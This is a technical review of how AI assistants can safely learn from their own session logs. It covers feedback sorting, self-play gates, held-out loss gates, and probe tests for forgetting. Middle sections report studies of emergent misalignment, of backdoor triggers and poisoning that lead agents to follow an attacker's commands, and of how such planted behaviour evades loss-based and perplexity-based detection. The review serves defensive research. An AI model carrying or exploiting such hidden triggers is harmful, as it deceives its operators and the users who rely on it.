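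In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each comment into single points. The model being trained, with its original weights, sorts the points by whether a fully valid answer to the original task would need them. A point that every valid answer must satisfy is a Fix, and one that a valid answer could leave out is a Spec, short for a specific refinement. A vague remark or an unrelated request is a Null and is not used for training.

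The two useful kinds go into separate adapters. The first adapter, called the Generalist, learns the Fix points. At each token of the logged response, training minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^G \,\|\, p^H) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^G \,\|\, p^B)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of token probabilities is from another. $p^G$ comes from the Generalist, $p^H$ from the original model when its prompt includes the Fix points, and $p^B$ from the original model without them. The first term moves the correction into the weights. The second, with $\lambda = 0.5$, keeps the adapter close to its earlier behaviour. The other adapter, the Specialist, reads a task and the Generalist's draft and either leaves the draft alone or proposes a small change. It changed fewer than 20% of responses on every test.

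Li and colleagues first trained on MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated user feedback. Their full method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. The score reached 51.9 when they discarded all Spec points, and 52.3 when they trained Fix and Spec points together into the Generalist. For Ministral3-14B, another open model, the corresponding scores were 53.2, 51.4 and 51.1. Turning every preference into a default therefore worked about as well as discarding the preferences.

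Training on real conversations helped less. Three standard methods that learned from whole comments made both models slightly worse on all four tests, which covered instruction following, response quality and knowledge. The selective method improved three of the four scores and barely changed the knowledge score. An independent model rated 97% of the simulated users' first comments as fully usable for training, but only 50% of the real users' first comments. The gap barely narrowed when the researchers matched the two sets by type of task. Results from simulated users can therefore overstate how much a live system would learn, although the lifelike simulated WebShop shopper was deliberately vague at times.

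This sorting determines a comment's scope but does little to check whether the comment is true. When the model assigns a role, it is given only the task and the point, so if the shop worker wrongly insists that the return window is 90 days, the model can catch the error only by using its own knowledge. The study also covers only two rounds of updates. Scores rose in both, but the scores of self-judging shopping agents also rose in their first days.

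### Checking the task before grading the answer

Some systems use self-play, in which a model writes and solves its own exercises without any users. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play to separate two kinds of control that the shopping experiments combine. A gate controls which exercises enter the training pool, and a reward then determines how the model learns from its answers to them.

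In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B writes short Python programs with inputs and learns to predict the output. The strict gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times. The researchers rewarded either a match with the true output or agreement among the model's own answers. Under the agreement reward, the model answers 16 times, and an answer that appears $k$ times earns $k/16$, whether it is right or wrong. The model's accuracy started at about 0.14.

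| Reward for writing and solving | Accuracy with the strict gate | Accuracy with no gate |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the true output | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Based on the model's own answers | 0.67 | 0.007 |

With the gate, the agreement reward, which doesn't depend on the true output, worked almost as well as the true-output reward. Without the gate, both failed. Under the agreement reward, the model learned to give the same answer all 16 times, which earns the maximum reward even if the answer is wrong. Under the true-output reward, the pool filled with programs whose output changes from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn. When the researchers switched to a tiny language in which every program has exactly one output, training without the gate still collapsed under the agreement reward but not under the true-output reward.

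They also let a fraction of bad programs through the gate under the agreement reward. Accuracy was 0.674 with none admitted, 0.651 with 20% and 0.004 with 40%. At 40%, an average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value, so an operator watching only that average would have missed the collapse. The effect of smaller fractions is harder to interpret. Admitting 5% from the start barely reduced accuracy, but in a run that used the strict gate for 150 steps and then admitted 5%, accuracy fell to 0.420 at step 450, compared with 0.674 in the run that stayed strict. Each setting appears to have been run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

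Models often tolerate more error when the exercises are fixed than in self-play. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), cited by Pu and colleagues, found that training with up to 15% wrong labels recovered most of the result achieved with correct ones. In self-play, bad exercises change what the model writes next, so errors compound. A nightly agent falls between the two because its users choose the tasks but the lessons come from its own attempts.

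The type of grading error also matters. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random mistakes mostly slow learning, while mistakes that the model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Wrongly rejecting good work tends to be less harmful. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a grader that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, but with a delay. An agent that learns from work users thanked it for could similarly learn whatever makes users thank it. Kongsilp's agents trained on attempts accepted in this way, but the study did not test whether they had begun to seek thanks.

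The nearest equivalent of the strict gate for a session log is a rule that admits only requests whose results someone or something could check. This rule would exclude the τ²-bench conversations that rely on what the customer says, even if the customer sincerely thanks the agent.

### Whether wrong lessons spread

Training a model on one kind of bad example can also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o and other models on answers to coding requests that contained security holes, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's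 team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone does not explain it.

Training on wrong answers can misalign a model even when the errors are harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Misaligned answers made up 4% of its responses to unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and more than 60% after training on the most absurd answers. The more strongly the original model disbelieved an answer, the more damage the training did. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by contrast, found that bad advice with subtle errors misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than bad advice with obvious ones. The results may differ because this advice could hurt someone who followed it.

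Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also planted single false facts about current events, as a nightly update might. A model that asserted the falsehood while still representing the truth internally became more misaligned than one that had come to represent the falsehood as true. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.2% of each of these datasets. The researchers suggest that a true update could also cause misalignment if the model internally represents it as false, but they did not test this, because all their true examples matched what the model already represented as true.

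On this evidence, an agent's ordinary failures are probably a small risk, because its mistakes are usually plausible to the model itself. It is more worrying if a user pressures the assistant into repeating a claim it would otherwise identify as false, and the pipeline then trains on the repetition. No study here measured either case in a nightly loop, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread.

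Diluting the bad examples may not be enough. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports sharp drops in GPT-4o's performance and safety when only 10% of its training data was incorrect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing in harmless data can hide the problem, so that the model behaves well on standard questions but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the bad training examples. For an agent that trains on its own sessions, those prompts would closely resemble its daily work.

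## What a held-out loss test misses

The damage gate compares the old and new weights on a fixed set $D$ of held-out text and accepts the update only if

$$\bar L(\theta_{\text{new}}; D) - \bar L(\theta_{\text{old}}; D) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\bar L$ is the mean loss per token, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the weights before and after the update, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest rise in loss, in nats, that the operator will tolerate.

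*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot-control model that learns from its own failures over five rounds. A gate rejects a round's adapter if its held-out loss is more than 10% above the original model's, or if it changes the robot's first action too much. All five adapters passed. The researchers chose the limits from experience, and they point out that the gate does not check how the robot performs on unseen tasks.

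### A cheap test for a broken model

The gate catches damage that affects many tokens. Too high a learning rate can make the model produce garbled text, and severe overfitting can make it answer everything in the style of last night's examples. In either case, the model will predict almost all ordinary text worse, and the mean loss will jump.

The test also takes very little compute and needs no human grader or second model. Dennis and colleagues' pipeline trains on about 18,000 exchanges for 8 epochs, which is about 14 million tokens if each exchange has 100 tokens. Scoring 100,000 held-out tokens adds less than 1% to that total.

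In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) tested a gate on models that update some of their weights after every 1,024 tokens as they write. Without the gate, the models learned from their own output over streams of about 128,000 tokens. Their loss on human-written text rose more than that of a control that discarded the updates, by an extra 3.01 nats in a model with 125 million parameters and 6.00 nats in one with 760 million. The gate scored each proposed update on separate human-written text and kept it only if the loss did not rise, which amounts to setting $\varepsilon$ to 0. At the end of the stream, the gated models were within 0.07 nats of the control.

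The gated models achieved this result mostly by refusing updates. The gate accepted 22 of 936 updates in the smaller model and 18 of 312 in the larger one, so the gated models hardly differed from the control. A stream of real text is a better test of whether the gate also accepts useful updates. On that stream, it accepted 89 of 113 updates, and the model ended up slightly better than one that kept every update.

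The held-out text has to come from outside the session. On average, a single update in these experiments lowered the loss on the text it came from and raised it on the next human-written passage, so it would have passed a test on the session's own text. The gate also works without knowing who wrote the training text. When Luo and colleagues had correct labels for who wrote the text, discarding every update from model-written text did slightly better than the gate. When about two in five labels were wrong, the gate did better, which is a good reason to keep it even in a system that records provenance.

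### How an average hides forgotten facts

Suppose the held-out set has 100,000 tokens and the operator sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 nats. The total loss can then rise by 1,000 nats before the gate rejects the update. If the model has forgotten 20 facts and each fills 10 tokens of the set, the loss on each of those 200 tokens can rise by 5 nats, which is enough to cut a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.006. The model could therefore forget all 20 facts almost completely and still pass. A forgotten fact that does not appear in the set adds nothing to the total.

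The model can do even worse on the damaged tokens and still pass if it improves elsewhere. If loss on the other 99,800 tokens falls by only 0.005 nats each, perhaps because the new training text resembles them in style, that offsets another 499 nats, and loss on the 200 damaged tokens can rise by about 7.5 nats each.

An accuracy score also hides losses that are offset by gains. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), training a Qwen model on new mathematics data lowered its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.2% to 39.7%. The net fall was 6.5 points, but 9.1% of all the problems went from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model near the edge of its ability can solve a problem once and miss it the next time.

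A gate that compares each night only with the night before can also miss gradual increases in loss. If the mean loss rises by 0.009 nats every night, every update passes, but after 30 nights the loss has risen by 0.27 nats. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is then 31% higher than at the start. The robot gate avoids this by always comparing with the original model. If it had allowed a 10% rise over the previous round, the total rise after five rounds could have reached 61%.

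The original model was not trained on what the user taught the assistant last month, so it cannot serve as a baseline for whether the assistant has retained it. An operator who wants to catch both slow drift and the loss of recent lessons has to compare each update with the original model and with more recent versions.

### When the mean condemns a good update

The mean loss can also rise while the model improves. Over twelve epochs, Dennis and colleagues tracked the mean loss on their test questions and the share that the model failed. The mean loss was lowest at epoch 3 and had roughly doubled by epoch 12, which normally suggests overfitting. But the failure rate kept falling until epoch 8, where it reached 19.6%. A gate that compared the mean loss at epochs 3 and 8 would have flagged the better checkpoint as damaged.

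Across the epochs, the mean loss correlated with the failure rate at −0.51 and the median loss at +0.99. The paper's abstract calls these correlations with accuracy, which would reverse their meaning. But the curves in the body of the paper show the median loss and the failure rate falling together, so the correlations must be with the failure rate.

Token losses have a heavy tail, so a few very bad predictions can raise the mean even when the median falls. In this experiment, the median fell from 0.23 nats to almost zero, while the 90th percentile, the value that one token in ten exceeds, rose from 4.8 to 11.9 nats. Guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would give about the same loss on those tokens. If a tenth of the tokens had a loss of 11.9 nats each, they alone would add about 1.2 nats to the mean.

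Such tokens don't necessarily mean the model has the facts wrong. The loss compares the model's predictions with one wording, while the judge in this experiment had instructions to accept any wording with the right content. *When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a similar experiment, in which a smaller Qwen model learned 120 invented facts. (CE stands for cross-entropy, another name for this loss.) Many of the worst scores came from fill-in-the-blank questions such as "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats ____". The model tended to put a question mark where the answer "Skyhold" belonged, although it correctly answered differently phrased questions about the same facts.

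This second experiment also shows that the median is not a safe replacement.

| | Epoch 4 | Epoch 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss (nats) | 0.216 | 0.346 |
| Median loss (nats) | 0.00094 | 0.00010 |
| 95th percentile of loss (nats) | 1.014 | 1.491 |
| Questions answered correctly | 87.7% | 84.8% |

The mean rose by 0.13 nats, thirteen times the $\varepsilon$ in the example above, while accuracy fell by only 3 points. The median improved even though accuracy fell. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest median would have selected epoch 12, while using the mean or the 95th percentile would have selected epoch 4, the most accurate one. Over all twelve epochs, however, the median correlated more strongly with the failure rate (+0.84) than the mean did (+0.27).

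Both experiments measured loss on questions about newly learned facts, whereas a damage gate normally uses ordinary text. Guo and colleagues also found a conflict between mean loss and judged quality on ordinary text, in small models that write children's stories. They trained one model to match all of a teacher model's token probabilities and another to match only the five likeliest tokens at each position. The second model had a higher mean loss (1.708 against 1.489 nats) but a lower median (0.525 against 0.632), and a judge model gave its stories slightly higher marks. Among models that differed only in size, learning rate and training time, ranking by mean loss matched ranking by story quality almost perfectly. The researchers recommend reporting the mean, median and 95th percentile, and looking more closely when they conflict.

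For finding forgotten facts, the median is even worse than the mean. If a token's loss is already above the median, any further increase leaves the median unchanged. In the earlier example, the 200 damaged tokens make up 0.2% of the set, too few to noticeably change the median or the 95th percentile. Luo and colleagues saw a similar effect with whole passages. Late in their streams, keeping the updates raised the loss on later text by 0.75 nats on average, but the median rise was 0.006. The loss rose by more than 0.5 nats in twelve of the 72 comparisons, and all twelve came from four of the 24 source texts.

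An operator can avoid choosing between these summaries by keeping the loss of every token. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how a language model's benchmark scores would change during its initial training. The network that received separate token probabilities made smaller errors than the one that received only their average. On eight of the ten benchmarks listed separately, the network that received the average did worse than one that received no loss information. Forecasting scores is a different task from detecting damage, but the individual values are available in both cases because a program must compute them before averaging them.

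### Facts that remain likely but unusable

A held-out set could miss forgetting even if it contained every fact the user had taught the model. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one of which was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new adapter, merged it into the weights and started the next fact from the merged model. Each update therefore built on the previous ones, as nightly updates would.

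The researchers compared two kinds of training data. In the repeated condition, the model saw the same sentence in two fixed formats. In the varied condition, it saw 24 examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the researchers tested the model on the first nineteen with new questions. Some tested recall, and others required the model to apply a fact, for example by explaining how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid. The model answered 1% correctly in the repeated condition and 46% in the varied condition. With a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

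The difference came from how the model learned the later facts. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the two kinds of training independently.

| Training on the ten later facts | First fact learned by repetition | First fact learned from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

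*Accuracy on the first fact after the model had learned the other ten.*

Teaching a fact more thoroughly didn't protect it from later updates. Adding a penalty that pushed each new adapter to respond to different input directions from the earlier ones didn't clearly help either. Accuracy on the harder questions was 47% with the penalty and 44% without it.

O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence for each fact. In 54 cases in the repeated condition (a case being one fact in one of three training runs), the model failed every question about the fact after the twentieth update. In the median case, the sentence kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact, so it was still much more likely than before. Of the 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained something from a fact the model had learned later.

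These findings are compatible because the loss on a sentence depends on how probable its words are when the model reads them in order, while an answer depends on which words are most probable after a question. The sentence about Zorvathine can remain far more likely than it was originally, but if a newer fact has become even more likely, the model answers with the newer fact.

Suppose that learning a fact raises the log-probability of its sentence by 30 nats, and later updates leave 69% of that gain. The sentence's log-probability is still 20.7 nats higher than under the original model, so a gate that compares against that model would count this as progress, even though the model can no longer use the fact. A comparison with the model just after it learned the fact would show a loss of 9.3 nats. Twenty such facts would lose 186 nats, less than a fifth of the 1,000 that the gate in the earlier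 example allows.

The study is a limited guide to real logs because its facts mostly contradict what the model already knew, while a supplier's returns policy usually contradicts nothing. Training on a repeated sentence also changed the weights more than training on varied examples, so the size of the update may explain part of the difference. The researchers infer that the model lost access to the facts rather than the facts themselves, but they did not show that anyone could recover them.

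Varied training also did damage far beyond the new facts. Accuracy on a mixed set of 100 mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting tasks fell from 81% to 62% over the twenty updates. A gate is more likely to catch a decline this broad.

### Behaviour that appears only on cue

Let $f$ be the share of held-out tokens that an update makes harder to predict, and let $d$ be the average rise in loss on those tokens. If nothing else changes, the mean loss rises by

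$$\Delta \bar L = f d$$

The false 90-day returns policy affects only text about one supplier. If the held-out set never mentions that supplier, $f$ is close to 0 and the gate accepts the update, even if the assistant now confidently tells customers the wrong return period.

Someone who plants content can deliberately make $f$ small. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A fraction of the training examples contain a short phrase and teach the model to agree with the user instead. The model accepts wrong suggestions almost every time the phrase appears. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, much as it would without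 the planted examples. An operator would have to guess the phrase to find it by testing.

Larger experiments show the same pattern. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to four billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% planted documents. They then turned the models into agents using clean data. The largest models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after the initial training, compared with 58.3% for a model trained without planted documents. When the prompt contained one kind of trigger, the finished agent carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts. Without a trigger, the models did so in at most 0.06% of samples.

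Both studies measured accuracy, and loss could change when accuracy does not, so the evidence that average loss stays flat is mostly indirect. However, Feng and colleagues found that a perplexity-based detector missed successful attacks on Qwen3-8B. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting planted behaviour, also includes difficulty of detection in its definition of a stealthy attack. The behaviour must appear only in response to its trigger, and an auditor must find it hard to notice a change in the model or elicit the behaviour.

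Planted content can remain harmful even in a large log. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 planted documents could create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

Clean examples can even help the attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor alone but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. From the clean examples, the model learns to link the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task in general, which also keeps the behaviour out of ordinary text, where the gate might have caught it. Session logs naturally mix a few bad records with many good ones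 of the same kind, though Clarke and colleagues did not test nightly updates.

### Whether a better test set would be enough

Adding more text of the same kind to the test set does not help the gate catch planted or forgotten content that is rare in that text. If one token in a million involves such content and its loss rises by 10 nats, the mean loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, a thousandth of the limit in the earlier example. A larger set would measure that rise more precisely, but the rise would still be far below the limit.

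Choosing the text carefully works better, at least for broad abilities. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) measured how training a Qwen model on science questions affected nine of its earlier capabilities. Most of them rose and fell together, so a few could stand in for the rest. The researchers tried choosing training settings with each of the 84 groups of three instead of the full nine. A group selected on the science task also led to the same choices as the full set on two other tasks, one involving tool use. An operator could therefore check general abilities with a small test.

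There is no such shortcut for individual facts. A model that still gives the correct returns policies for nineteen suppliers may have lost the twentieth, and nobody can choose text that exposes a trigger without knowing what the trigger is. The same problem applies to honest errors. The held-out set would catch the 90-day claim only if it included a sentence giving the correct 30 days, and an operator who knew to include that sentence could have corrected the log instead.

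If the operator draws the held-out text from the same logs as the training data, the test can favor updates that teach the error. Suppose the assistant repeats the false number "90 days" in several sessions, some of which are used for training and others held out. An update that teaches the number then lowers the held-out loss. The test measures only how well the model predicts the held-out text, so it can't detect errors in that text.

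Scoring each fact separately would help the gate catch forgotten facts, but only those in the held-out set. With a limit of 1 nat per token for each fact, all 20 forgotten facts would fail. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar gate for agents that rewrite their own written instructions. It compares the old and new versions on each test item, counts a new failure more heavily than a repaired one, and accepts a change only if the gain is statistically significant. If the gate reuses the same items every night, some updates will pass by luck and the chain of updates will gradually fit the test. *PACE* (2026), which concerns changes to an agent's control logic, draws a fresh sample of tasks for each comparison and requires a gain of at least 0.02. Neither system changes model weights, but the same rules could apply to an adapter.

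A gate can also score what the model does. In the WebShop simulation, Luo and colleagues replaced the loss with the reward the agent earned on validation tasks. This gate accepted 10 of 180 blocks of updates, and the agent bought exactly the right product in 18.5% of tasks, compared with 10.5% with every update and 16.0% with none.

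## How to check what an update kept and what it changed

Suppose last night's update taught the shop worker's assistant a new supplier's returns policy. The operator can run the same probes on the old and new weights instead of relying on one average. A probe is a question or task that tests one thing and is never used in training. Some probes cover lessons from earlier nights, such as other suppliers' policies. Others cover general skills such as arithmetic, requests the assistant should refuse, and nearby facts that should stay the same, such as the new supplier's delivery times. A probe should require the model to produce an answer, because a model can fail every question about a fact even when the sentence stating that fact has kept most of its log-probability.

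In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) separately judge acquisition (whether the model learned the new material), retention (whether it still recalls it later) and locality (whether unrelated answers stayed the same). They set a threshold for each before looking at the results. A measurement passes if its whole uncertainty range clears the threshold, fails if the whole range falls short, and is inconclusive if the range crosses it. An update has to pass every required check, so fast learning cannot make up for failing another check.

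In the experiments, LoRA training on altered facts passed the acquisition test in all six settings but never passed the retention or locality tests. ROME, a method that edits a fact by directly changing one of the model's matrices, passed acquisition and retention in all 13 settings but never passed locality. A separate test set a limit of 5 percentage points of damage to unrelated answers. One ROME setting did an estimated 4.64 points of damage, but it did not pass because the range around that estimate, 3.08 to 6.42, extended above the limit.

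*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring an agent's immediate gain from experience against an agent without it, then measuring again after a delay and further learning. Weights change only when they are updated, so for consolidation the number of later updates matters more than the number of days. The operator needs to keep old probes in the test, because even mostly clean lessons faded in Kongsilp's longer shopping runs.

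### Consolidation and retention rates

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, measure how much of the benefit of having a text in the prompt survives once the text is gone. Let $M$ be the original model, $M'$ the updated one and $C$ the text. $Q^+$ is a set of questions whose answers the text should change, and $Q^-$ a set whose answers should stay as good as before. $P$ is the average score, with $C$ in the brackets when the model has the text in its prompt. The consolidation rate and the retention rate are

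$$CR = \frac{P(M',Q^+) - P(M,Q^+)}{P(M,Q^+,C) - P(M,Q^+)}, \qquad RR = \frac{P(M',Q^-)}{P(M,Q^-)}$$

Suppose the assistant correctly answers 20% of questions about the new supplier before the update, 90% with the policy in its prompt, and 76% after the update without the policy in its prompt. The prompt raised the score by 70 points and the update raised it by 56, so the consolidation rate is 56/70, or 80%. If the score on other questions falls from 75% to 72%, the retention rate is 72/75, or 96%.

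In the main test of repeated updates, Zhang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 50 altered facts one after another. The better version of their method, which adds new units to the model's feed-forward layers, reached a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. A version that adds low-rank matrices reached 80.6% and 97.2%. Among the older editing methods, ROME had the highest consolidation rate, at 28.5%.

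Both versions used replay, which mixes older training examples into a new update to limit forgetting. In a separate comparison that tracked the first 25 facts, each version with replay still correctly answered more than 96% of questions about a fact after 25 later updates. Without replay, accuracy was 40.5% for the version with added units and 8.0% for the low-rank version, even though the earlier additions stayed frozen.

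The retention and consolidation rates are most useful together, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. In a test that taught Qwen models new programming libraries, two methods that update a model as it reads kept 98 to 101% of its other abilities (retention) but recovered at most 11% of the possible gain (consolidation). When the task was to stop answering questions about certain subjects, SHINE, which generates an adapter directly from a text, had a consolidation rate of 100 to 103% but a retention rate of only 4 to 10%.

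The consolidation rate also becomes unstable when the text summary of past experience hardly helps. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, one model completed 60.3% of tasks without the summary and 64.7% with it. The low-rank update lowered its score to 56.3%, which gives a consolidation rate of −92%. These percentages are consistent with three attempts at each of the 100 test tasks, in which case the denominator, the gain from the summary, is only 13 successes out of 300 attempts.

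The retention rate depends on what the operator puts in $Q^-$. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to stop answering questions about certain subjects, scores on neighbouring facts fell by roughly 9 to 20 points, while accuracy on a general reasoning benchmark fell by at most 3.3. In another experiment, they trained a power-seeking persona into two models and reported retention rates of 99 to 100%, because they measured retention only by fluency. Their other retention tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. None checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so an operator who cares about refusals needs separate probes for them.

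### The worst-kept lesson

An average retention rate can hide one lesson that has almost disappeared. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, report the lowest rate instead. They work with models that store each weight in 4 bits, so each stored value represents a small range of weights. Training moves a weight only within its range, so rounding recovers the original file exactly. After every second task, they round the updated weights to new stored values, which makes room for more learning.

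In one experiment, models learned six sets of facts in sequence, with replay. The 1.7-billion-parameter model kept at least 84.9% of what it had first learned from each set. In two runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the lowest figures were 94.0% and 92.8%. These are measured results, but an operator could use such a figure as a threshold that an update must meet. In another sequence, retention of the first task after five later updates was 84.8% with replay and 19.3% without it.

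A model can stay above its retention floor while becoming worse at learning. In the first 8B run, recall of a newly taught task fell from 0.761 to 0.376 over the sequence. Keeping 94% of a task first recalled at 0.376 leaves a recall of only about 0.35. General skills also need their own test. Over the whole cycle, the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 13.7 points, and scores on three other benchmarks fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

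### Checking whether weights can replace a stored record

*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps written records of its experience and also trains on them. A test determines when the agent can stop looking up a record because its weights have learned what the record provided, so the results apply to text memory and weights combined.

The agent first collects records of its own attempts and of demonstrations by a stronger teacher model. Each record includes the skill involved, the outcome, the source and the episode it came from. A skill can then enter training if the agent already performs it well enough and has enough records of it, or if there are at least two successful demonstrations of it. The demonstration rule lets the agent train on skills it cannot yet perform. Without it, success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, fell from 90.3% to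 85.8%. Both demonstrations can come from the same episode, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

Before training, the system reserves some successful records as probes. It trains a LoRA adapter on the rest, then runs each skill's probes in two ways. The new weights answer without access to the stored records, and the base model answers with access to them. If $A_W$ and $A_M$ are the two shares of correct answers, the agent can release the skill's records only if

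$$A_W - A_M \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad A_W > \alpha$$

The margin $\delta$ limits how far the weights can fall behind, and the floor $\alpha$ is the minimum score. The skill must also have contributed at least one valid training example and have at least one probe. If the skill passes, the agent uses the new weights for it and archives most of its records. Otherwise the records stay available, and the agent may still use the adapter alongside them if the combination does better on a further probe.

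Take two invented cases with 20 probes each, a margin of −0.10 and a floor of 0.5.

| New weights, no records | Base model with records | Difference | Above the floor? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 (0.65) | 14 of 20 (0.70) | −0.05 | Yes | Release the records |
| 8 of 20 (0.40) | 9 of 20 (0.45) | −0.05 | No | Keep the records |

The 50% floor stops the agent from releasing records when neither they nor the weights help much. Yang and colleagues tested five question-answering skills. On questions with several answers, the weights beat the records but missed the floor, so the agent kept those records. Parsing complex questions also failed, because the weights did worse than the records. The other three skills passed.

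The researchers then applied four release policies to the same trained model and the same 600 records, and tested each on held-out questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts. The F1 score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Policy | Records still retrievable | F1 | Change from keeping all (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 600 | 71.1 | – |
| Release after the probe test | 269 | 70.9 | −0.2 (−0.6 to 0.2) |
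| Release at random | 269 | 67.6 | −3.5 (−3.9 to −3.1) |
| Release straight after training | 13 | 66.8 | −4.3 (−4.6 to −4.0) |

The comparison with random release is the most informative because both policies leave the same number of records. The probes evidently identified skills whose records the agent could do without. The intervals reflect the choice of test questions and, for random release, the choice of records, but not the variation between training runs, since the researchers used a single trained model. They also did not test whether the decisions hold up after many further updates.

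### What 20 probes can tell

In the first invented case, the model answered 13 of 20 probes correctly from its weights. A standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 43% to 82%, so the true rate could easily be below the floor. A model with a true rate of 40% would get 11 or more right, and so meet the floor, about 13% of the time. A model with a true rate of 65% would miss the floor about 12% of the time.

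The comparison with the base model adds more noise. If both had a true rate of 65% and their errors were independent, the weights would fall behind by three or more probes, and so fail the margin, about one time in five. Their errors usually overlap because they answer the same questions, which makes such a failure less likely. An operator needs about 350 probes to estimate a rate near 65% to within 5 points.

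Some of ENGRAM's decisions used far fewer probes. On an online-shopping task, the controller released records after the weights and the base model each matched all three probes. On a question-answering skill, the weights passed 2 of 5 probes after one update while the base model with records passed 4, so the controller kept the records. After the next update, the weights passed 3 and the base model with records passed 2, and the controller released the records. A model with a true success rate of 40% would pass at least 3 of 5 probes about 32% of the time.

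An operator who asks 20 probes four times each still has a sample of only 20 probes, because attempts at the same probe share its difficulty. *Learning on the Job* (2026) accounts for this in its tests of an agent with text memory and frozen weights, which attempts each of 97 tasks four times. The analysis treats the task as the unit when estimating uncertainty and compares conditions task by task.

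### When chance looks like change

The next step after comparing averages is to count which probes the new model gained and lost. Such counts need a test of their own. If $b$ probes go from wrong to right and $c$ from right to wrong, and nothing but chance is at work, each of the $n=b+c$ changes is equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

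$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{i=\max(b,c)}^{n}\binom{n}{i}2^{-n}\right)$$

On 100 shopping goals, Yang and colleagues' system succeeded 47 times and the base model 44 times. The system succeeded on 14 goals that the base model had failed and failed on 11 that the base model had completed ($p = 0.69$). With 25 changes, the split would have to be at least 18 to 7 for $p$ to fall below 0.05.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how much an unchanged model appears to change. They ran Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, set to always pick the most likely token. The model seemed to learn six problems and forget nine between runs. Most of these changes came from batching, where a server processes several requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. When they sent requests one at a time instead of 64 at once, the number of changed verdicts fell from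 16 to 4.

The study's remedy is to sample each problem 128 times and compare success rates. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it also pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model to get 1,408 baseline answers per problem. An exact test then gives the probability of a gain at least as large as the observed one if training had changed nothing. Testing 1,000 unchanged problems at a 5% threshold would flag about 50 by chance, so the study also limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged problems. When each of the 11 baseline runs was treated in turn as if it came from a trained model, the test flagged nothing. Four baseline runs were too few to estimate the noise of another common measure reliably.

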